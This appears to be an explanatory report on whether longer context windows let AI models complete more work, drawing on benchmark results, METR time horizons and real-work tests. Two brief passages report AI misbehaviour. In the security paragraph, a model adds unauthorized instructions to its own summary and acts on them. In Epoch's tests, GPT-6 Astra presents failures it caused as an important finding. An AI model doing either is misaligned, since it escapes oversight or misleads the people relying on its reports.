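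The researchers used GPT-5 as the main model, with a context window of 272,000 tokens, and the cheaper GPT-5 mini for the pieces. They chose tasks that need different amounts of the input. The code questions depend on a few files, and the research questions on a few of 1,000 documents. The counting task (OOLONG) requires the model to classify nearly every line and add up the results. In the pairs task, the model must list all pairs of entries that meet some condition, and the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the input's length.

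| Method | Code questions, 23,000 to 4.2 million tokens | Research, 6 to 11 million tokens | Counting, 131,000 tokens | Pairs, 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full input | 24.0 ($0.13) | does not fit | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) |
| Agent with retrieval | 22.0 ($0.06) | 51.0 ($0.71) | 38.0 ($0.61) | 24.7 ($0.75) |
| Compaction | 58.0 ($1.31) | 70.5 ($0.57) | 46.0 ($0.13) | 0.1 ($0.13) |
| Program, no other copies | 58.0 ($0.18) | 88.0 ($0.44) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 43.9 ($0.69) |
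| Program, one level of copies | 62.0 ($0.11) | 91.3 ($0.99) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) |
| Program, three levels of copies | 58.0 ($0.15) | 92.0 ($0.51) | 58.0 ($0.51) | 76.0 ($0.39) |

The first two columns show that a model can answer questions about 11 million tokens with a window one-fortieth as large. They don't show that GPT-5 uses long inputs badly, because many of the inputs were too long for its window. Most of the gain comes from moving the text out of the context, since the program does nearly as well without extra copies of the model. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, reached 94% on the research questions when given the documents in a file to search.

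The other two columns are a fairer test because the whole input fits. In the counting task, the program with one level of copies scored 12 points higher than full input, at three times the cost. Full input helped least in the pairs task, which uses the input most thoroughly. GPT-5 scored almost zero there with all 32,000 tokens in view. A program can instead classify the entries one at a time and use ordinary code to pair them.

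The other methods could probably do better than their results in the table. The retrieval agent also received the full text in its prompt, which sometimes overflowed its context window. To save money, the researchers had GPT-5 nano, a much weaker model, write the summaries for the compaction method.

Costs also vary a lot from run to run. The median run with a program cost less than the median run with full input, but a few runs in which the model struggled to find an answer raised the average. The accuracy advantage also disappears on short inputs. Zhang and colleagues found the program consistently better only above about 16,000 tokens.

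Dividing a problem can worsen results if the model divides it badly. In a test of long reasoning, the method raised GPT-5.2's overall score from 38.7% to 50.6% but cut its mathematics score from 26.0% to 5.6%. With hints on how to divide the problems, the mathematics score rose to 32.0%. Qwen3-Coder often made programming errors, and adding more levels of copies lowered its scores on several tasks. The method therefore depends on how well the model plans and writes code, which has little to do with its context window.

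### Summaries and notes in long jobs

An agent produces much of its own input, so its developer must decide how to handle the growing history. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, and let it use up to 10 million tokens per question. The software summarized the history whenever it reached 200,000 tokens, although the model accepts up to a million. Mythos 5 answered 88.0% of the questions correctly. On DRACO, a test of writing research reports, Anthropic allowed up to a million tokens and did not summarize the history, because summarizing did not help significantly.

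Teams of agents did better still on BrowseComp. The best score, 93.3%, came from a lead agent whose helpers kept their own contexts throughout the job, up to a million tokens each, without compaction. Another setup started a new helper for every subtask, each with a window of 200,000 tokens. It was slower and used more tokens, probably because each new helper had to catch up, according to Anthropic. This is some evidence for keeping a long history, though the lead agent in the slower setup also had to wait for all its helpers to finish.

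Most programs use a fixed rule to decide when to summarize. In *Context Language Models*, Shao, Shen and colleagues (2026) let the model decide. They put its context in a file that it can edit with ordinary commands, and each edit changes what the model reads at the next step. In one run, a model supervising other agents kept a scoreboard of their progress, edited it 163 times and never needed more than 8,000 tokens of context.

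The table compares this method with summaries like those in Codex. The 27-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.6-27B, had a limit of 32,000 tokens. BrowseComp-Plus resembles BrowseComp but uses a fixed collection of documents.

| Task | Model | Score, summaries | Score, editable context | Computation saved by editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | Qwen3.6-27B | about 53% | 59.4% | 21.5% |
| Command-line tasks (TBLite) | Qwen3.6-27B | 67.0% | 73.7% | 9% |
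| Improving software for 12 hours | Qwen3.6-27B | 42.3 | 44.6 | 59% |
| BrowseComp-Plus, before training | Qwen3.5-9B | 34.7% | 28.8% | 62% |
| BrowseComp-Plus, after training | Qwen3.5-9B | 42.1% | 42.5% | 39% |

The smaller model was worse at managing its own context until the researchers trained it. After training, the two methods were equally accurate, and editing mainly saved computation. The savings already account for the main drawback of editing, which is that a change in the middle of the context forces the model to recompute the KV cache for everything after it. In a 24-hour test with six GPT-5.6 Sol agents and a limit of 272,000 tokens, editing produced a 65% greater improvement in software speed than summaries did for the same money.

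Shao and colleagues also built simple tests that need memory but little reasoning. In one, GPT-5.4 had to keep a Sudoku board up to date as a user sent moves. The total input was up to 768,000 tokens, 24 times the 32,000-token limit. Summaries sometimes lost or invented entries, and no existing method was perfect on all the tests. GPT-5.4 could have taken in the whole input at once, but that would not have been a safe alternative, because it scored only 36.6% on MRCR at similar lengths.

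These comparisons rank methods for working within a small context window. They can't show whether a newer model would do better with its complete history in a million-token window.

Summaries and editable contexts also carry a security risk, because an instruction that gets into them can influence everything the model does afterwards. Shao and colleagues cite an OpenAI report in which a model added unauthorized instructions to its own summary and later acted on them.

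Of these tests, the closest to learning on the job used Slay the Spire, a game in which players build a deck of cards and fight through several acts. Anthropic had Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 play it. Letting the models keep notes in files improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as Opus 4.8's. Fable 5 also reached the final act three times as often. The size of either gain can't be worked out from the ratio, and a game has clearer feedback than most jobs. Anthropic had tested both models at a million tokens on GraphWalks, so a larger window is unlikely to explain the difference. Fable 5 probably wrote better notes or used them better.

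### Which tasks need everything in view

A model doesn't need the whole input at once if it can tell where to look. It can do this for most questions about a few facts in a large collection, as long as the question or an earlier result supplies a word to search for. It also doesn't need to see everything together when the work divides into independent pieces, even if every piece matters. For example, it can classify 10,000 customer complaints one by one and let a program count them. GraphWalks doesn't require the model to read the whole input at once either, since a short program could follow the links without error.

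Search is harder when nobody knows what to look for until they have read both passages. A definition on page 300 of a contract may change the meaning of a clause on page 12, even though the two share no unusual word. An editor checking a novel for contradictions can't list them in advance. Translating one sentence into Kalamang from a grammar book may require a dozen rules, and a model can search for a rule only if it has some indication that the rule exists. The case for giving the model the full text is strongest for these tasks, but the experiments above test them very little and don't show how well current models do them with the full text as input.

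Many jobs combine both kinds of work. A programmer who renames a function can search for every use of it, but one who changes what it does must also consider code that relies on the old behaviour without mentioning the function. An agent can open the files likely to be affected and run tests to catch what it missed. It may not need the whole codebase in its context, but it needs enough room to hold the related files together.

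The context window is therefore a poor measure of how much text a system can handle. GPT-5 worked through inputs 40 times as long as its window, and Oskin's software let Mistral 7B find codes in inputs 32 times as long as those in its training. According to Anthropic, the payments company Stripe had Fable 5 make a change in a day across a codebase of 50 million lines. At ten tokens a line, the codebase is about 500 million tokens long, or 500 times the model's window, although the model probably didn't have to read most of it.

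The context window still limits how much text a model can consider together, how long an agent can work before it has to summarize, and how many steps the main model in a recursive system can take, since each step adds to its history. Increasing the window from 32,000 tokens to a million makes all of this much easier. A further increase to 100 million would mostly help with tasks that can't be done by searching the text or dividing it into parts, if models could use that much text accurately.

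These comparisons don't settle whether a model could learn a job from months of records, since the longest ran for about a day. A proper test would give one model the full record of several months' work and another only its own notes, then compare how well each did the next month's work.

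## Whether models with more capacity complete more work

The length of the tasks that models can finish has grown much faster than their context windows. In November 2023, leading models succeeded half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person about four minutes. Two years later, Claude Opus 4.5 had the same success rate on tasks that take a person about five hours, with the same 200,000-token window that Anthropic had offered since Claude 2.1. Progress has been less impressive on real office and freelance work, where the best models of 2026 still usually fall short of professional standards.

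### How METR measures the length of a task

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures completed work by the task time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with a set of 170 tasks. The shortest 66 are single steps of up to 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Another 97 take between one minute and 30 hours. One of these, a 56-minute task, is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another and write a program that does it. The other seven are eight-hour research problems in machine learning.

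Skilled professionals with about five years' experience made timed attempts at most of the tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so a task completed once in one hour and once in four hours counts as a two-hour task. The professionals made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. Researchers estimated the times for the remaining 21 tasks.

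Each model then attempts each task about eight times, using software that lets it run tools. Kwa and colleagues count every attempt as a success or a failure and fit a curve, which can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is h. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and the chance of success is 50%.

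The table shows the curve for an imaginary model with a horizon of two hours and a β of 0.86.

| Human time for the task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 23% |
| 40 hours | 7% |

This model's 80% horizon is five times shorter than its 50% horizon, which is typical. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

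The horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model runs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A 50% horizon also doesn't mean that a model has an even chance of completing every task of that length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

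### How fast the horizon has grown

The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in April 2025. Kwa and colleagues calculated that it doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. At that rate, it grows 3.4-fold a year.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) updated the estimates with 228 tasks and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The doubling time since 2019 stayed the same, but recent growth looked faster.

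| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

As with context windows, the estimated growth rate depends heavily on the starting date. It also depends on which tasks METR includes. The new tasks lowered the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the measured growth between them faster.

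Part of the recent speed may come from measuring task difficulty in human time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the models. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. On METR's new tasks, GPT-4o had a horizon of about five minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, about an hour. Horizons passed through the easier range between those two models, which probably makes the 17-fold rate look faster than the underlying progress.

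Estimates for individual models get less certain as horizons lengthen. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729 minutes. People had completed only five of the 31 longest tasks under timed conditions, so the lengths of the other 26 were estimates. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, and the estimate for Opus 4.6 reached about half that within weeks.

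METR corrected a statistical error in March 2026, so its current figures may differ somewhat from the January ones. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

The growth rate is more reliable than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human timings and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the timings could make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3, and counting people's failed attempts would lengthen the horizons by 28% to 47%. A remaining risk is that METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest testers, which could have distorted the trend.

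METR published new results on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also describes those capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Newsroom America says time horizons in the original plot doubled every four months. That matches METR's rate for models since 2023, but the March 2025 plot showed a doubling time of seven months.

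### Horizons compared with context windows

If models finished longer jobs because their context windows were longer, window length and job length should have grown together. The table compares METR's January 2026 estimates with the advertised windows.

| Model | Release | Window (tokens) | Horizon in minutes (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, long version | March 2023 | 32,000 | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
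| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 128,000 | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 200,000 | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 200,000 | 121 (74–201) |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 200,000 | 101 (58–170) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 200,000 | 320 (170–729) |

OpenAI quadrupled the context window between the first two models, but the time horizon hardly changed. On METR's older tasks the horizon did rise, from 5.4 to 8.5 minutes, but that is far less than fourfold.

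Anthropic's models, by contrast, gained a longer horizon while the standard window stayed at 200,000 tokens. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon grew 5.3-fold in nine months, doubling in less than four. METR's first estimate for Opus 4.5 was slightly shorter, at 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). The rise is too large to be noise, since even the low end of the interval for Opus 4.5 is 1.6 times the high end for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An error in METR's timings would also affect both models in much the same way. Fithian's flat stretch doesn't explain the rise either, because both horizons are longer than 30 minutes.

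GPT-4 Turbo, released in the same month as Claude 2.1, allows a rough comparison over a longer period. Opus 4.5's time horizon was 89 times as long as GPT-4 Turbo's, but its context window was only 1.6 times as large.

Window growth was therefore not necessary for the rise in horizons during those years, but long tasks probably require some minimum window size. GPT-2 could take in only 1,024 tokens, too few to hold the files and error messages of an hour's programming. A window of 200,000 tokens, with summaries where needed, seems to have been enough for tasks of several hours.

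A more serious alternative is that models got better at using the same 200,000 tokens. Epoch AI's estimates of usable length offer little support for this in the spring of 2025. The usable length of o3 was about twelve times that of Claude Opus 4 with extra reasoning, but its horizon was only about 20% longer (121 minutes compared with 101). Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4 had nearly the same usable length, but Opus 4 had a longer horizon. However, the estimates are unstable, and they come from tests of finding passages and answering questions about stories, which may have little to do with how well a model remembers its own work on a program.

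Training also changed. Kwa and colleagues attribute the longer horizons mainly to improvements in reliability, reasoning, tool use, and the ability to adapt to mistakes. Any of these could lengthen the horizon without changing how a model handles long inputs.

Opus 4.6 had a context window five times as large as that of Opus 4.5, and its time horizon was a little more than twice as long. But Anthropic had also trained a better model, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the longer horizon came from the larger window.

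### Whether long tasks test the use of context

In an online exchange about METR's results, one commenter argued that context limits had hardly eased, because models still had nothing like a person's long-term memory. Around 2021, some sceptics had thought that GPT-3's short context might be a permanent bottleneck. Windows of 100,000 and 200,000 tokens seemed to prove them wrong, but the commenter thought it was too early to conclude that.

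Another participant agreed that models deeply understood far fewer than 200,000 tokens, but saw no reason to think this number had stopped growing. The participant considered success on long tasks the best available evidence, because a model that could not use its earlier work would fail at them. Success on longer tasks therefore implied better use of context, at least where context was what limited performance.

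A task can be long without needing much memory. If each step depends only on the result of the last one, a model can get further just by making fewer mistakes. Other tasks require the model to learn from everything it has done so far. When a Claude model played Pokémon, for example, it got stuck in loops and had to relearn the same things dozens of times. METR's data-conversion task may be of the first, easier kind, since all the example files could fit in the context window at once.

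METR's own definition somewhat favours the second participant. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. A search through ten million words doesn't count as a long task, because many people or copies of a model could divide it up.

Kwa and colleagues also read through failed attempts by two models and sorted them by cause.

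| Cause of failure | GPT-4 Turbo | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Giving up too early | 8 | 16 |
| Errors in reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

A model that repeats a failed action is failing to use information already in its context. GPT-4 Turbo did this in 39% of its failures and o1 in 6%. This is direct but small-scale evidence that newer models use their recent history better. The two sets of failures aren't perfectly comparable, because o1 failed at harder tasks.

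The first commenter has better support in what METR's tasks leave out, the months of experience with a project that very long inputs are supposed to supply. METR designs the tasks so that a newcomer can start without background knowledge. When Kwa and colleagues tested real changes to METR's own software, contractors took five to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The models succeeded as often as the contractors' times would predict, but less often than the maintainers' times would predict. By those ratios, Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes corresponds to only about 18 to 64 minutes of work by someone who knows the project.

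Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, tests this kind of memory more directly, because a manager has to keep track of orders, stock and money over many days. Some models' failures there support the first commenter's view that models lacked a working long-term memory. But those models failed well before their context windows were full, so a larger window would not have prevented their bad decisions. The result is also a problem for the second participant, since success on METR's tasks did not guarantee coherent behaviour in a longer and less structured job.

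Both participants can be right if they mean different things by "context". Models got better at using the last few hours of their own work, which is what METR's tasks require. This evidence doesn't show that they can build up knowledge over weeks, as an employee does.

### Results on real work

METR scores its tasks automatically, which is possible only when a program can tell success from failure. Much paid work can't be checked this way. METR found that agents did substantially worse when people judged their output as a whole.

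Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design, data analysis and planning research projects. In the first round, six models attempted 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Evaluators scored the work against the criteria a human employee would have to meet. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch AI would need a score of 100% before handing a task over completely.

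The models tended to meet the easier criteria, so a score of 65% does not mean that they did 65% of the work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style to copy but produced a cluttered chart.

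Neither failure seems to have been caused by too small a context window. Both models accept about a million tokens, and the chart's designer needed only a handful of examples. GPT-6 Astra finds passages in inputs of that length almost without error, so a model can be excellent at finding passages and still misread its own experiment.

Epoch AI published another round of tests, with newer models, on 17 November 2026. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others. None met the standard for employees, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on Epoch AI's index of general capabilities. The tests cover one small research organisation, which judges by its own standards, but they are closer to an ordinary job than a list of well-specified programming problems is.

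Most of the evidence from outside software comes from the Remote Labor Index, a collection of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, audio and graphic design. Human evaluators compare a model's work with what a paid professional delivered for the same project. The automation rate is the share of projects in which they judge the model's work to be at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives these rates.

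| Model | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Best agent when the index began | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

The best rate has risen more than sixfold, partly because the software around the models has improved. Fable 5 still failed to match the professional in 84% of projects. Anthropic and OpenAI have tested the last three models on inputs of about a million tokens, so comparing these models also holds the window roughly constant. Fable 5's rate was nearly twice that of Opus 4.8 and two and a half times that of GPT-5.5.

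These tests measure whether a model can replace a person on a task, but most people use models as assistants. In 2025 METR ran a trial in which experienced software developers worked on projects they knew well and could use AI on a randomly chosen set of tasks. They took 19% longer when they could use AI. Random assignment makes this strong evidence about those developers and the tools of early 2025, when the longest horizons were about two hours, but it is weak evidence about the much stronger agents of late 2026.

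METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) lists an update on how AI affects developers and an exploratory attempt to estimate time savings from transcripts of coding agents at work. Transcripts are easier to collect than trial results because nobody has to give up AI for half of their tasks, but someone has to guess how long the work would have taken without AI.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a larger estimate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, summarize METR as concluding that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They put the speed-up from AI alone at 1.7-fold. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed the majority of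 the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR says much of this evidence was open to several interpretations.

Models seem to do much worse in AI companies' internal work than benchmarks suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares OpenAI's and Google's data on their own work with horizons extrapolated from METR's results. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's figures rely on converting a general capability score into a horizon, so they don't show that METR's direct measurements are wrong by that much. Familiarity with the code could explain a good part of the gap, as METR's maintainers were five to 18 times as fast as contractors.

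How much work models complete may depend more on their judgment than on their capacity. In METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of programming problems with automatic tests, but they have no comparable signal for whether a research idea was worth pursuing.

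### Why usefulness can grow more slowly than capacity

Increasing the amount of text a model can process brings diminishing returns. In the programming sessions that SemiAnalysis recorded, raising the limit from 272,000 tokens to 675,000 would accommodate nine more requests in every hundred. Raising it from there to ten million would accommodate at most one more. For the work people already do, most of the benefit comes from the earlier increases, though they might find new uses for the extra capacity.

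Reliability also limits how much a model can achieve in a long job. If a job has n steps, each step independently succeeds with probability p, and one error ruins the result, the chance of finishing is pⁿ. A model that gets 99% of steps right has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of completing a 100-step job.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Length with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
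| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.5% | 95% | 61% | 0.7% | 138 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |

Halving the error rate on each step doubles the length of job that the model finishes 50% of the time. If developers halve the error rate every few months, that length will grow exponentially, even though accuracy on each step rises only from 99% to 99.5% and then to 99.75%. A user who looks at single answers would hardly notice the difference.

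Real agents can also correct mistakes. If the model with 99% accuracy corrects nine errors out of ten, only one step in 1,000 leaves an uncorrected error, and its chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. A larger context window raises neither figure unless the errors come from missing information.

This simple model doesn't fit METR's data exactly. It implies that an 80% horizon should be about three times shorter than a 50% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues measured a factor of four to six. Tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, which spreads successes and failures over a wider range of task lengths.

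Someone also has to check the work. In an invented example, a task takes a person 60 minutes, the model gets it right half the time, and the person needs 15 minutes to instruct the model and check its answer. If the answer is wrong, the person does the task from scratch. The average is 15 + 0.5 × 60 = 45 minutes, a quarter less than the person would take alone. If instructing and checking take 41 minutes, the average rises to 71 minutes, which is 18% longer than working alone and close to the 19% slowdown in METR's trial.

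Longer inputs can make a model's answer harder to check. A manager can compare a two-page answer with a ten-page contract in a few minutes, but confirming that a model has missed nothing in 3,000 pages may take as long as reading them.

When AI speeds up only part of a project, the rest soon takes up most of the time. If AI makes 60% of a 100-day project ten times as fast, the project takes 6 + 40 = 46 days, which is 2.2 times as fast overall. Making the same part 100 times as fast would save only about five more days. This may help explain how horizons could grow severalfold a year while METR estimated that research at Anthropic was only about twice as fast as before.

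Organisations also add delays. An insurer whose model can read a whole claim file still has to decide who is responsible for a wrong payment, and may need to rewrite its approval rules before the model can act on what it reads. Hong and colleagues note that AI's economic effects seem to be growing more slowly than its benchmark scores. They attribute the gap mostly to what benchmarks measure, but slow adoption would produce the same pattern.

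### When a small improvement unlocks a whole task

Usefulness can also grow faster than capacity, because many tasks have an accuracy threshold above which an employer can stop checking every result. In the example of the 60-minute task, a model that is right 90% of the time and needs 15 minutes of instruction and checking still takes an average of 21 minutes of a person's time. If accuracy reaches 99%, an employer might automate the instructions and check only one result in ten. The average would then fall to about a minute and a half, a reduction of more than 90%, though a few errors would get through.

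Context windows have similar thresholds. A contract of 210,000 tokens doesn't fit in a window of 200,000, but with a slightly larger window, a model might be able to compare every clause with every other. Making the window ten times larger again wouldn't help with that contract.

Epoch AI planned to include making basic charts in its test, but removed the task because Fable 5.1 made an acceptable chart at the first attempt most of the time. Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. Hong and colleagues expect much larger economic effects as models reach the human standard on more tasks. If so, progress in any one job would look slow for years and then sudden. A basic chart needs very little text, though, so a longer context window probably didn't contribute to Fable 5.1's success at this task.
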